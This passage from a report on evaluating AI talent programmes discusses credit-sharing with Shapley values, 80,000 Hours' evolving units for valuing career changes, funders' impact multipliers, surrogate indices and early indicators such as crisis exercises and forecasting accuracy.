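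The Shapley value, named after the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley, divides credit so that the shares always add up to the total. It imagines the programmes joining one at a time in every possible order, and gives each the average of what it adds when it joins. For programme i among n programmes, the value is

**φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]**

The sum covers every group S without programme i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of programmes in the group, and v(S) is what that group would achieve on its own.

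With two programmes, each programme's value is the average of what it adds when it joins first and what it adds when it joins second. If both are necessary, a programme adds nothing when it joins first and one placement when it joins second, so its value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. If either is enough, it adds one placement when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, so its value is also ½.

| | Both necessary | Either enough |
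|---|---|---|
| Placements with one programme | 0 | 1 |
| Placements with both | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual effect of each | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of counterfactual effects | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |
| Sum of Shapley values | 1 | 1 |

### The case for Shapley values

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that people trying to do good should use the Shapley value instead of counterfactual effects, partly because it gives sensible answers where counterfactual effects do not. For example, Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so the world would still have had it if one of them had not. Each man's counterfactual effect is therefore zero, even though somebody deserves credit for calculus. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

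He also argues that the usual method can lead people to choose worse projects. For example, if Alice and Bob each have $1,000, they can fund a joint project that produces 15 units of good or separate projects that produce 10 units each. If both support the joint project, each has a counterfactual effect of 15, which looks better than 10, but the separate projects would produce 20 units in total. The Shapley value of the joint project is 7.5 for each donor, so donors who compared Shapley values would choose the separate projects.

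Sempere applies the same idea to hiring. Suppose a post produces 100 units of good and three equally qualified people, who would otherwise be idle, could fill it. The employer has a counterfactual effect of 100 and each applicant has none. The Shapley value gives 75 to the employer and about 8.3 to each applicant. This suggests that a programme supplying one more qualified junior should claim only a small share of the credit.

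The reporting rule in Biden's order might be similar. If the rule needed a willing White House and a proposal from either of two outside groups, the White House would get two thirds of the credit and each group one sixth. If only RAND could have proposed it, RAND and the White House would get half each. The evaluator has to trace the decision to find out which case applies before using the formula.

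The shares also depend on whom we count as a separate contributor. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity sends reminders that lead 500,000 more people to get vaccinated, using a system that an Indian state has already built. If the state government counts as one contributor, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. If we count ten government bodies, all of them necessary, it falls to about 45,000, although the charity has done the same work. A fellowship's share would also fall if we counted its funder and mentors separately.

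The information needed also grows quickly with the number of contributors. Ten contributors can form 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, and the formula requires an estimate of what each group would have achieved, though almost none of them ever existed. An evaluator who struggles to say what would have happened without one adviser is unlikely to know what would have happened without a particular six of the ten.

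### What the next grant will change

A funder choosing the next grant needs to know what the money will change, given what everyone else is already doing. Using Shapley values to make that choice can lead to the wrong grant. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the joint project. Alice can complete it and add 15 units, or fund her own project and add 10. If she compares her Shapley value of 7.5 with 10, she will choose her own project, and the total will be five units lower.

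The error can also favour a wasteful grant. Suppose a fully funded course will place ten people, and a new fellowship would place the same ten. The fellowship's Shapley value is five placements, but funding it adds none. A grant that let another programme place three extra people would do more good.

One answer is to treat commitments that will not change as given. If Bob's commitment is fixed, Alice is the only contributor left, and Sempere notes that a single contributor's Shapley value equals their counterfactual effect. His example works best when Alice and Bob are both still free to choose, but then they could talk to each other and compare the totals.

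A funder should use the marginal effect to decide on the next grant. Someone paying for both a course and a fellowship should compare their combined cost with their combined effect. Shapley values are more useful afterwards, for reporting the results of several programmes without jointly claiming more placements than there were people.

### A working rule for sharing credit

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge at least 10% of their income to charity, has had to deal with the problem of dividing credit. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) estimated that each new pledge led to about $15,000 in donations to highly effective charities that would not have happened without the organisation. But other groups also recruit pledgers, and Giving What We Can then helps them keep giving. If the recruiter claimed credit for the full $15,000 and Giving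 What We Can also claimed credit for its later support, they would count some of the same donations twice.

The evaluation therefore recommends that whoever recruits a pledger claim $10,000, and that Giving What We Can claim $5,000 for support over the life of the pledge. Whitfield did not use a formula to set these figures, which the evaluation calls "ultimately subjective". The aim was to give everyone the right incentives and keep the rule easy to use. The evaluation cites some evidence that recruitment matters more than later support. About 85% of pledgers who said the organisation had influenced their giving listed the pledge among the reasons.

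In its evaluation for 2025, Giving What We Can kept the $10,000 figure but doubled the credit for recruiting someone to a shorter trial pledge, from $1,000 to $2,000, because it now thought trial pledges were worth much more. So a simple rule can change as the evidence improves, as long as everyone changes it together.

The rule does not remove all double counting. Some donors would give nothing if either Giving What We Can or GiveWell, which recommends charities, were missing, yet Giving What We Can counts their donations in full. Whitfield argues that because GiveWell already exists, Giving What We Can's incentive to work with such a donor should reflect the full donation. The full amount is the right figure for deciding whether to approach the donor, but anyone adding up the two organisations' results would need to subtract the overlap.

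To find the overlap, organisations have to ask about it. *Impact evaluation toolkit for giving multiplier organisations v0.1* (Whitfield, 2025) suggests asking donors who else deserves thanks for their gift and letting them choose several answers. AI programmes could ask alumni the same question about their jobs.

A course and a fellowship that often share participants could then agree to split the credit for each shared placement, such as a quarter to the course and three quarters to the fellowship. The split would be wrong for many individuals, including anyone who had a job offer before the fellowship began, but the programmes' combined total would no longer exceed the number of people placed.

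## Putting a single value on career changes

After dividing up the credit for a placement, an evaluator still has to estimate how much the placement was worth. Suppose one course helps 20 people into junior research posts, and another helps two people become heads of AI policy in their ministries. The first course did ten times as well if we only count placements. A funder who prefers the second is already giving each senior post more than ten times the weight of a junior one, even if the funder never writes the weights down.

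80,000 Hours began publishing its attempts to value career changes in 2014, and by 2019 it had replaced its unit of value twice.

### From counting changes to weighing them

By the end of 2013, 80,000 Hours knew of 107 significant plan changes, counted under its original rule, which required a 20-point shift in confidence. It put its total costs at about £370,000, or £3,500 per change. It had spent £147,000 of this, and the rest was its estimate of what its staff could have donated if they had taken well-paid jobs instead.

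Staff then tried three ways of judging whether the changes were worth that much in donations to good charities. People pursuing high earnings credited 80,000 Hours with £700,000, almost twice the cost, before any correction for bias. If the other 68 people's changes were worth as much on average, the total would be about three times higher.

The second method counted working time. If each of the 107 people moved a fifth of their next four years to something new, 80,000 Hours had redirected about 85 years of work. It had used about 18 years, including the labour its money could have bought, so it would break even if the redirected work became about 20% more valuable. This estimate relies on people's stated confidence being a good guide to what they will do. For the third method, staff looked at 13 of the most promising cases, including the founders of two new organisations and someone going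 into politics, and thought these alone probably justified the costs. They guessed that the changes were worth between one and ten times their cost.

80,000 Hours dropped the 20-point rule in 2015. According to its *New definition of a significant plan change*, such a shift was hard to measure, and someone who went from 80% to 100% confidence in the same plan technically qualified. To qualify under the new definition, a person had to say that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. Staff would count these changes every month, estimate their average value every year or two, and multiply the count by that average to get total impact.

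Counting each career change as one kept difficult judgements out of the monthly figure, but it also let the figure rise while total impact fell. Someone who kept the same job and began giving away 10% of their income counted the same as someone who gave up an academic career to enter politics. Staff could have raised the count by focusing on whichever kind of change was easier to produce.

80,000 Hours next used the impact-adjusted significant plan change, a unit for which staff rated each change. In a typical change rated 1, someone took the Giving What We Can pledge because of 80,000 Hours, and staff expected them to donate a middling amount for a pledger. Staff rated a change 10 if they would trade ten such changes for it. Todd reported that successful moves into the organisation's priority careers generally rated 10 or higher if 80,000 Hours had played an important role. By 2016, 80,000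 Hours had recorded just over 1,500 points in total, and it later added ratings of 100 and 1,000.

By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had recorded more than 130 career changes rated 10 and was trying to produce more rated 100, which were larger shifts into more senior positions. According to the *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review*, donors and researchers typically thought that getting someone into such a position one to three years sooner was worth over $1 million in extra donations. If the ratings were proportional to value, a change rated 1 would be worth about $10,000. Giving What We Can later estimated a similar value of $15,000 for a new pledge, although its figure is an average and the rating of 1 describes a typical pledger.

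A scale like this makes impact look heavy-tailed regardless of the evidence. If staff give 90 people a score of 1, nine people a score of 10 and one person a score of 100, that one person accounts for 36% of the points. The result reflects a judgement that careers differ by factors of ten, so it cannot be evidence for that judgement.

### Why the points system ended

The points were also hard to use in managing the organisation. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, a public list last updated in early 2023, describes how the organisation set out in 2017 to triple its points while concentrating on changes rated 10. But its planned projects were better at producing changes rated 1, and the more valuable changes took one to three years to appear. It abandoned the target halfway through the year. In 2018 staff let their standard for a 10 rise over time, so they reported about 20% too few.

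The most serious problem emerged when Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Coefficient Giving, contacted some of the people behind the top plan changes in 80,000 Hours' 2018 review. She asked in more detail what would have happened without 80,000 Hours, and some described a much smaller role for it than the one reported in the review. She estimated that the review had overstated the organisation's impact on the tracked changes by a factor of two.

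80,000 Hours then re-examined its records and found that five changes it had rated 100 or more did not meet its new standard. It concluded that it had been too ready to believe it had altered the long-term direction of people's careers, especially when they already had ties to effective altruism and others in the movement might have helped them make the same move.

It also found errors in how it valued speed. When it helped someone into a job sooner, it had not properly accounted for what they would have learned in the meantime. For example, an engineer who joins an AI safety team two years early contributes two extra years of work. But if two more years in industry would have made her 5% more productive for the next 20 years, starting early also loses the equivalent of one year of work, which halves the net gain.

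Many donors had not found the points useful, and staff had often not found them useful for deciding what to do next. In 2019 the organisation spent about one year of full-time staff work designing two replacements: a count of criteria-based plan changes and a new unit of value.

### Years of work at someone's peak

That unit was the discounted, impact-adjusted peak year, or DIPY. Its name lists most of the adjustments. It measures a career change in years of work at the person's most productive, gives more weight to some kinds of work than others, and counts later years for less than earlier ones. It is also meant to include only changes that would not have happened without 80,000 Hours. A simple formula that makes all these adjustments, though not the organisation's own, is

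**V = q × (w − w₀) × Σ sₜ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ**

- q is the chance that the person would not have made the change without the programme.
- w is the value of a peak year in the new career, compared with a peak year in some benchmark job.
- w₀ is the value of a peak year in the career they would otherwise have had.
- sₜ is how productive they are in year t, as a share of their peak.
- r is the discount rate, and the sum runs over every year they spend in the new career, starting at t = 0.

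A hypothetical lawyer moves into AI policy after an advising call. She works at half her peak productivity for five years and at her peak for ten, then leaves the field. That makes 12.5 peak years, or about 6.3 after discounting at 10% a year. If a peak year is worth two benchmark years in AI policy and half a benchmark year in law, the move adds 1.5 benchmark years per peak year, or about 9.4 in total. If there is a 40% chance that she would have stayed in law without the call, the programme's impact is about 3.8 DIPYs.

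A constant discount rate fits poorly with the theory that people trained now will help with later decisions. At 10%, work done ten years from now counts 39% as much as the same work today. If an important decision about AI arises in the lawyer's eleventh year, that year may be worth more than all her other years combined. An AI policy fellowship would do better to weight each year by the chance of such a decision and how senior the person will be by then.

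80,000 Hours does not rely heavily on the unit. Arden Koehler, who worked there, described its DIPY estimates as "very rough", because it is hard to learn what would have happened otherwise and how many people fail to respond to surveys. 80,000 Hours last did this kind of analysis in 2020. Koehler said staff preferred to track measures such as time spent on the website and clicks on the job board, which are much easier to record and which they think tend to lead to valuable career changes.

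### Finding the few cases that matter most

The DIPY estimates came from studies of the most valuable changes. Staff looked for the people who seemed to have done the most good, interviewed each one about their career and the part 80,000 Hours had played in it, then often spoke to others who could judge the work. One year a third party did the interviews, to make polite answers less likely. Staff then made a rough estimate of each person's impact by multiplying a few informed guesses. They did the same for a random sample of criteria-based changes, to compare the top cases with ordinary ones. At the time, evaluation as a whole took about 5–10% of staff time.

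It would be simpler to study a random sample alone, but that works badly when impact is heavy-tailed. Imagine a cohort of 60 in which one person does 59 units of good and each of the others does one. The total is 118, and one person produces half of it. An evaluator who studies 20 people at random has a two in three chance of missing that person:

| | Chance | Average in the sample | Estimate for all 60 | Compared with the true 118 |
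|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample misses the top person | 2/3 | 1.0 | 60 | About half |
| Sample includes the top person | 1/3 | 3.9 | 234 | About twice |

The estimates average 118 over many samples, so the method is unbiased. But an evaluator usually takes only one sample, and in this cohort no single sample can give an estimate close to the true value.

Studying the top cases separately solves this. The evaluator values each of them directly, uses a random sample to estimate the average for everyone else, and adds the two parts:

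**Total = value of the top cases + (number of other people × average value in the sample)**

In the cohort of 60, this gives 59 for the top person plus 1 for each of the other 59 people, or 118 in total, even if the evaluator samples only a few of those 59. It works only if the evaluator finds the top person. If that person left no public record and ignored the survey, the estimate is again about half the true value.

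Errors in valuing the top person also matter far more than errors in valuing anyone else. Doubling the top person's value raises the total from 118 to 177, while doubling the value of one of the 59 ordinary participants hardly changes it.

The estimates for top cases are also the most likely to be too high. Suppose all 60 people did equal good, but staff overrated half of them by a factor of two and underrated the rest by the same factor. Any ten people they picked as the best would then look twice as valuable as they were. This may partly explain why the 2018 top cases looked weaker when Cotra checked them. A second evaluator who has not seen the first ratings can correct for this overestimate if they do not make the same mistakes.

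Heavy tails also make programmes difficult to compare. If two equally good programmes each have 60 participants, and each participant has a one in 60 chance of being exceptional, there is about a 46% chance that one cohort will include at least one exceptional person and the other will include none. The first cohort will then look at least twice as valuable, and a funder who cut the second programme for that reason would be acting on luck.

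Estimates for past years can also change. In the 2020 review, Todd lowered his previous year's estimate of the plan changes the organisation produced per staff member in 2018 and 2019 by 20%, and raised his estimate for 2016 and 2017. Some changes take years to become visible, so a recent cohort will often look worse than an older one even if it is just as good.

### What a multiplier measures

Some organisations put a monetary value on career changes so that they can compare spending on them with other spending. The largest recent example is Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), which reports on an open call for programmes that help people into high-impact careers. Coefficient Giving received 474 applications and awarded $13,075,301 to 28 organisations. It expects each dollar to create about $5,500 of social benefit, but calls this estimate early and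 uncertain.

Coefficient Giving measures benefits against the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It assumes that a dollar does 100 times as much good for someone with a hundredth of that income, so cash transfers to very poor people score roughly 100. A score of 5,500 means that the grants should do about 55 times as much good per dollar as cash transfers. If so, $13 million spent on careers would do as much good as about $720 million in cash for the poor.

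The 5,500 is an average weighted by the size of each grant, over about 85% of the grants. It could mean that all the money returns about the same, or that a tenth of it returns 50,000 and the rest about 560. A funder could be much more confident in the first case, because in the second, one mistaken estimate could remove most of the value. Publishing the median or the range would show which case is closer.

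The grants are also weak evidence about AI programmes. Thirteen of the 28 support work on several causes, and the other 15 focus on one or two, most often global health. The grants include a vaccine-training programme at Johns Hopkins University and a World Bank fellowship for government analysts. Coefficient Giving judged the career-advising programmes linked to effective altruism by how many high-impact transitions they could produce for their budget, so their scores depend on what counts as such a transition and how much each one is valued.

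High Impact Professionals, which helps experienced people change careers or give more effectively, reports a multiplier of 16.2 for 2025. It estimates that it supported more than 50 high-impact career transitions and about 70 new giving pledges, together worth $2.5 million that would not have existed without it. Dividing that value by the multiplier implies costs of about $154,000. Even if all the value came from the career transitions, they would be worth less than $50,000 each on average.

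Coefficient Giving's figure is 340 times High Impact Professionals', but the two use different scales, so the ratio doesn't show how much better Coefficient Giving's grants are. High Impact Professionals uses Giving What We Can's assumptions for its pledges, so its dollars are probably closer to dollars donated to effective charities. If such a charity scores 1,000 on Coefficient Giving's scale, a multiplier of 16.2 becomes 16,200. A fair comparison would need the same baseline, the same rules for what would have happened otherwise and the same way of counting costs.

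The choice of which costs to count can greatly change the multiplier. In 2014, 80,000 Hours counted the money its staff could have donated from other jobs, which made its costs two and a half times its spending. The same adjustment would cut a multiplier of 16.2 to about 6.4. High Impact Professionals has fewer than two full-time staff but relies on many volunteers, whose time also has value.

To its credit, High Impact Professionals removed a few transitions that it had counted in earlier years but that never happened. A multiplier based on intended moves needs this kind of follow-up because people can plan a change and then stay where they are.

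### The weight given to the cause

A researcher who works on global health grants raised the main objection to all these units in a discussion with 80,000 Hours staff. He thought the impact adjustment was probably the biggest source of uncertainty in a DIPY, because problems can differ in importance by many orders of magnitude. Someone who doubts that advanced AI is a serious risk, or fears that sending more people into AI will increase that risk, could reasonably value the same career changes at zero or less. An outside funder would find it hard to trust the total.

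The invented lawyer shows how strongly the weight can dominate:

| Assumption changed | DIPYs |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8 |
| No discount for later years | 7.5 |
| 20% chance that she would have stayed in law, instead of 40% | 1.9 |
| AI policy is worth 20 benchmark years, not 2 | 49 |
| AI policy is worth the same as law | 0 |
| AI policy work does harm, at −1 per year | −3.8 |

An evaluator might spend months narrowing the estimated chance that she would have stayed in law from 20–60% to 30–50%. That effort barely matters if two funders disagree by a factor of ten about the value of AI policy. An organisation can also revise its own valuation later. If it decides that AI matters more than it had thought, as 80,000 Hours did when it narrowed its focus in 2025, it will value its past AI placements more highly, although nobody's career has changed.

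Outsiders often do not know which weights an organisation uses. In early 2020, a staff member at 80,000 Hours informally polled several people heavily involved in effective altruism. They thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers two to five times more highly, relative to its other priorities for the long-term future, than its staff did. If people this involved misjudged the weights by that much, few donors could have interpreted a weighted total correctly.

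The designer of Animal Advocacy Careers' evaluation system agreed with the researcher that such ratings are hard for outsiders to interpret, and said his own system had similar problems even though it covered only animal advocacy. But he thought the ratings were still worth tracking for internal decisions, even if others disagreed with them. The researcher accepted the approach in theory but wanted the weights modelled in much more detail.

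The reply is sound for choosing between grants, because a funder cannot avoid weights. Suppose two programmes cost the same, and one causes ten moves into AI policy while the other causes 25 into global health. Counting the moves equally is also a judgement, because it gives both causes the same weight. It is more useful to report that the AI programme is better only if one move into AI policy is worth more than 2.5 moves into global health. Each funder can then decide using their own weights.

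A funder can make many comparisons without a cause weight. If two AI safety fellowships place people in similar jobs, the value of working on AI safety multiplies both results and cancels out, so the funder needs to compare only the number of placements caused, the quality of the work and the cost. The funder does need a weight when the alumni do different kinds of work, for example if one fellowship mostly places people at AI companies and the other at regulators.

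### When the value is negative

The career that an evaluation values most can turn out to be the most harmful. 80,000 Hours interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, on its podcast and presented him on its website as a positive example of earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud the following year. 80,000 Hours wrote that it deeply regretted featuring him so prominently. It removed most references to him and changed how it vets such stories.

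A study of top cases in 2021 would probably have given someone in his position a very high value, because the donations were visible and the fraud was not. Interviews with people who could judge his work might well have supported that rating. In the cohort of 60, if the top person did 59 units of harm instead of 59 units of good, the total would fall from 118 to zero, because the harm would cancel the 59 units of good done by everyone else.

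A career change that looks successful can also do harm. Before 2019, an adviser at 80,000 Hours was too relaxed about the risks of some biological research. The person they advised published work in that area to advance their career, and later regretted it because they thought it might help others develop dangerous technologies. A programme that counted publications or jobs in biosecurity could have recorded this as a good outcome.

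Asking participants about harm finds only some of it. In the 2022 user survey, 26 people, or about 1% of respondents, said that 80,000 Hours had reduced their impact, mostly because it had demoralised them or led them into jobs that did not suit them. Koehler warned against taking the low number at face value, given who tends to answer such surveys. Respondents were also judging their own impact, and someone who believes their work is useful will report a benefit even if that work does harm. The 1,021 positive answers and 26 negative ones therefore do not show that the total impact was positive.

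For AI programmes, people disagree most about whether a placement does good or harm when the job is at a company building the most advanced systems. Koehler worried that 80,000 Hours' advice on these jobs might be wrong. If such a job has a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 20 units of harm, its expected value is one unit. If the chance of harm is 35% instead, the expected value is minus half a unit. Evaluators probably can't tell 30% from 35%, so for a job like this they should report a range that includes negative values.

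Evaluators should also look for the worst cases as carefully as the best. If they ask experts which alumni have achieved the most, they could also ask them whose work worries them, and let them answer anonymously. A fellow who helped an AI company release a dangerous system sooner would then count as a large loss, instead of as one more alumnus with a senior job in AI.

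## Choosing indicators before the challenges arrive

Valuing a career change today requires guessing about decisions that nobody has made yet. A funder who waits for those decisions may not learn whether the training helped until it is too late to train anyone else. An evaluator can instead choose early outcomes, write down what they should look like if the theory behind the training is right, and use them to predict the later outcome. Doctors do something similar when they judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, before they know whether patients live longer.

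### Learning from an older group

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early outcomes into one prediction of a late outcome. The method needs data on two groups of people. For an earlier group, the evaluator knows both the early outcomes and the late one. For a more recent group, the evaluator knows who took part in the programme and everyone's early outcomes, but the late outcome has not happened yet.

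The evaluator first uses the older group to work out the average late outcome for people with each combination of early outcomes and background:

**μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, P = O]**

Here Y is the late outcome, S is the early outcomes, X is what the evaluator knew about people before the programme, and P is the person's group (O for the older group, E for the newer one). The prediction, μ, is the surrogate index, which the evaluator calculates for everyone in the newer group. If a lottery decided who took part, the estimated effect is the average prediction for participants minus the average for everyone else in that group.

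Suppose earlier policy fellows who held a relevant post after 18 months had a 30% chance of being senior officials ten years later, while the others had a 5% chance. A new fellowship raises the share in relevant posts after 18 months from 35% to 50%. The index predicts that the share who become senior officials will rise by 0.15 × 25, or 3.75 percentage points, which is about four more senior officials for every 100 fellows.

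The prediction is right if three conditions hold. In the notation, W shows whether someone took part, Y(1) and S(1) are their outcomes if they take part, Y(0) and S(0) are their outcomes if they don't, ⊥ means "is unrelated to", and the vertical bar means "among people who are alike in".

- Unconfoundedness, W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, P = E. Among people with the same background, those who took part would otherwise have done as well as those who did not. A lottery guarantees this on average.
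- Surrogacy, W ⊥ Y | S, X, P = E. Once we know someone's background and early outcomes, knowing whether they took part tells us nothing more about the late outcome.
- Comparability, P ⊥ Y | S, X. People with the same background and early outcomes have the same prospects in both groups.

When surrogacy fails, the index can understate or overstate the fellowship's long-term effect. If the fellowship gives people contacts who help them years later, whatever their first job was, the index will miss that benefit. But ambitious people may find relevant posts early and rise higher later, so part of the 25-point gap between the older fellows may come from ambition. Moving a less ambitious person into the same post would then help her less than the index predicts. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden causes like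 this make long-term effects look too large. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a way to correct for them.

### The test in California

Athey and colleagues tried the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial in Riverside County had followed 5,445 people for nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside its long-term results and predicted the programme's effect there from the first few quarters of data. They used 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as their older group, ignoring which of them had received the programme.

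The true effect was a rise of 6.4 percentage points in the average employment rate over the nine years. These are some of the predictions, in percentage points:

| Quarters observed | Average effect so far | Effect over nine years predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, someone who assumed the early gains would last would have expected almost twice the true benefit. The index allowed for the fading because it was based on data from the other places about how well early employment predicts later employment. Its estimate for earnings was also close, a gain of $239 a quarter compared with the true gain of $249. With only one quarter of data, though, it missed most of the effect on employment.

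This result is impressive because people in Riverside differed substantially from those in the other three places in ethnicity and in their earlier work and earnings. But everyone in both groups received welfare in the same state and had taken part in trials of the same programme. Even so, comparability did not quite hold. Over the nine years, people in Riverside worked less than people elsewhere with the same background and the same first six quarters. The difference was small, about one percentage point, but too large to put down to chance.

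Athey and colleagues also used the six quarters of data to calculate the range of possible effects without assuming comparability. The range ran from −7.6 to +19.4 points, so an evaluator could not tell whether the programme had helped or harmed.

### No earlier AI transition

AI talent programmes could meet the first condition with a lottery, and could make the second more plausible by recording several early outcomes. They cannot meet the third, because no past group has been through an AI transition. Without data on how people's early careers affected their decisions during one, evaluators cannot calculate μ, so the method cannot give a figure for the whole chain from programme to outcome.

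An evaluator could use data from another group, such as health officials who trained before the COVID-19 pandemic. But *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) defines two sets of data as comparable when early and late outcomes have the same underlying relationship in both. A pandemic and a race to build superintelligence may require quite different skills.

Simple surrogates can work well at technology companies, though not always. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, who thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. For example, Netflix researchers reviewed 200 experiments and found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of them.

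However, the experts warned that simple surrogates can do badly when a company launches a new product or radically changes an old one. Early effects can also reverse. When Facebook removed some of its quality filters for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. An AI transition would be a much more radical change than a new ranking of posts, and it would take much longer.

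A partial index is still possible. The first MATS cohorts began in the winter of 2021–22, so an evaluator could use them to measure how well a fellow's position at 18 months predicts whether they hold a relevant role four years after the programme. Applying that relationship to recent cohorts would give an early estimate of the part of Δp that lasts. This estimate would also become less reliable if AI took over much of the junior work, as the employers MATS Research interviewed expected.

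The later links need separate indicators. Most of these indicators are hoop tests, which the theory must pass, but passing them is only weak evidence for it.

### Posts, advice and staying in the field

An indicator can stop predicting anything once people try to raise it. Athey and colleagues give the example of an online advertisement. Clicks may predict sales when the advertisement is informative, but clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product. Also recording how long people stay on the seller's website would expose some of the clickbait. One commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit recommended that programmes choose a short-term performance measure and reward a manager for improving it. That might improve a programme quickly, but it would also give the manager a reason to raise the number in whatever way was easiest.

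Holding a post with authority over a relevant decision is the indicator closest to h, the chance that an important decision arises while an alumnus can affect it. Job titles are a poor guide to authority. A head of AI strategy may mainly write speeches, while a deputy director in the same ministry can stop the purchase of an AI system. Before the study begins, an evaluator could list about ten decisions, such as whether a company may release a model that failed a safety test, then use organisation charts, written procedures and interviews to record who can approve, block or draft each one. The list has to be final before anyone checks where alumni work, because a programme could otherwise add minor decisions that its alumni can affect.

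Being consulted predicts whether someone without formal authority will get a chance to change a decision. Witness lists and ministers' published diaries show some of the people officials consult. But meetings take officials little effort, and an adviser who wants a high count can request them and respond to every public consultation. An evaluator could also ask officials every year whom they would call first about a particular problem, without showing them any names, and count how often they name participants and how often they name people from the comparison group. Advisers would find it harder to inflate these answers.

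Staying in the field predicts whether people will still be available when a decision comes. If 85% of those in relevant work remain each year, 44% will still be there after five years and 20% after ten. A programme can track most people by checking their public profiles on fixed dates. However, it can inflate its retention rate by widening its definition of the field, or by giving alumni small grants that keep them nominally in it. Someone who leaves for three years in a finance ministry may also return with more authority, so leaving is not always a loss. Counting the months each person spends in relevant roles, including after they return, would deal with some of these problems.

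### Performance in crisis exercises

An exercise can show how people handle a decision they have not yet faced. Participants and people from the comparison group could read the same scenario, in which a company has lost control of a model, and have two hours to write advice to a minister. Judges would score the advice without knowing who had attended the programme. If the scores predicted performance in real events, they would help estimate d.

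The time limit matters because people may decide differently when they have to hurry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis. He believed the American side would have taken a much riskier course if forced to decide within 24 hours.

A programme could game an exercise by rehearsing the scenario with its fellows beforehand. Outsiders would therefore need to write a new scenario each time and keep it secret until the exercise begins.

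Organisers seldom test disaster exercises against real events. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* found that studies most often evaluated them with questionnaires, debriefings and exams afterwards. These methods can show what people thought or learned, but not how they would act in an emergency.

A better study was possible in Manchester because health services there had practised for an attack with mass casualties shortly before one happened. They held two exercises in March 2017. One was a discussion, and the other, Exercise Socrates, sent 187 simulated patients through the region's hospitals in real time. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed treatment. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 86 health workers who had responded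 to attacks in Britain in 2017, 79 of them in Manchester. Thirty-six of the 86 had taken part in an exercise.

Those who had taken part rated how well their training had prepared them at 3.61 on average, compared with 3.06 for the others. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the study compared the groups on 18 measures. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their own response on the night (4.06 and 3.94), or on coordination or communication.

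The interviews suggest that the ratings missed some of the benefit. One person said the exercise had taught them to keep space in the operating theatres for head injuries, which changed their decisions that night. Socrates had also given hospitals the confidence to use a new, unfinished plan for distributing patients. A better plan helps everyone who responds, including people who missed the exercise, so comparing them with people who attended would not detect that benefit.

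Skryabina and colleagues overstate their findings when they call them "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. The findings rest on responders' own accounts, and attendance was not randomly assigned. The study gives some support to running exercises as training, but it cannot show that a high score predicts a good response, because it recorded who took part in the exercises, not how well they did.

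*Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* comes closer to testing that. It compared doctors' performance in a simulation of trauma triage with their performance at work. Doctors who were better at diagnosis in the simulation were also better at it at work, but only if they had high caseloads. Doctors' willingness to transfer patients in the simulation did not match what they did with real patients. Officials making the first decisions of an AI transition will all have low caseloads, which is a reason not to rely on exercise scores alone.

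### A preparedness index and a pandemic

The Global Health Security Index, which scores how well countries have prepared for a pandemic, came out in October 2019. A pandemic began shortly afterward, so the index was tested sooner than most indicators that researchers choose in advance.

Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the index's scores with COVID-19 death rates in the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries it rated as better prepared tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so the better-prepared countries tended to have lower death rates. Someone who judged the index after a few months would have thought it worse than useless, but would have defended it if they had waited until the following summer.

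How researchers counted deaths also mattered. *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* (Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer, 2023) points out that countries with strong health systems may record more of their deaths, which makes those countries look worse. It cites a study that avoided this problem by using excess deaths over two years, and adjusted for each population's age. The study found that countries with higher scores had fewer deaths. The part of the index covering government effectiveness and public trust had the strongest relationship to deaths.

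Stoto and colleagues conclude that preparation is necessary but not sufficient, because a country also needs leaders who will use it. A fellow may likewise be well trained but work for a minister who ignores her. Before each fellow arrives, an evaluator could record how often the office follows expert advice, so that a receptive office does not make her look more effective than she is.

### Forecasting accuracy

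Someone who can forecast well may notice a danger early or see that a policy will fail. An evaluator can measure this by asking participants and the comparison group for probabilities on the same questions, such as whether a parliament will pass an AI law by June. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

**B = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²**

Here n is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability someone gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

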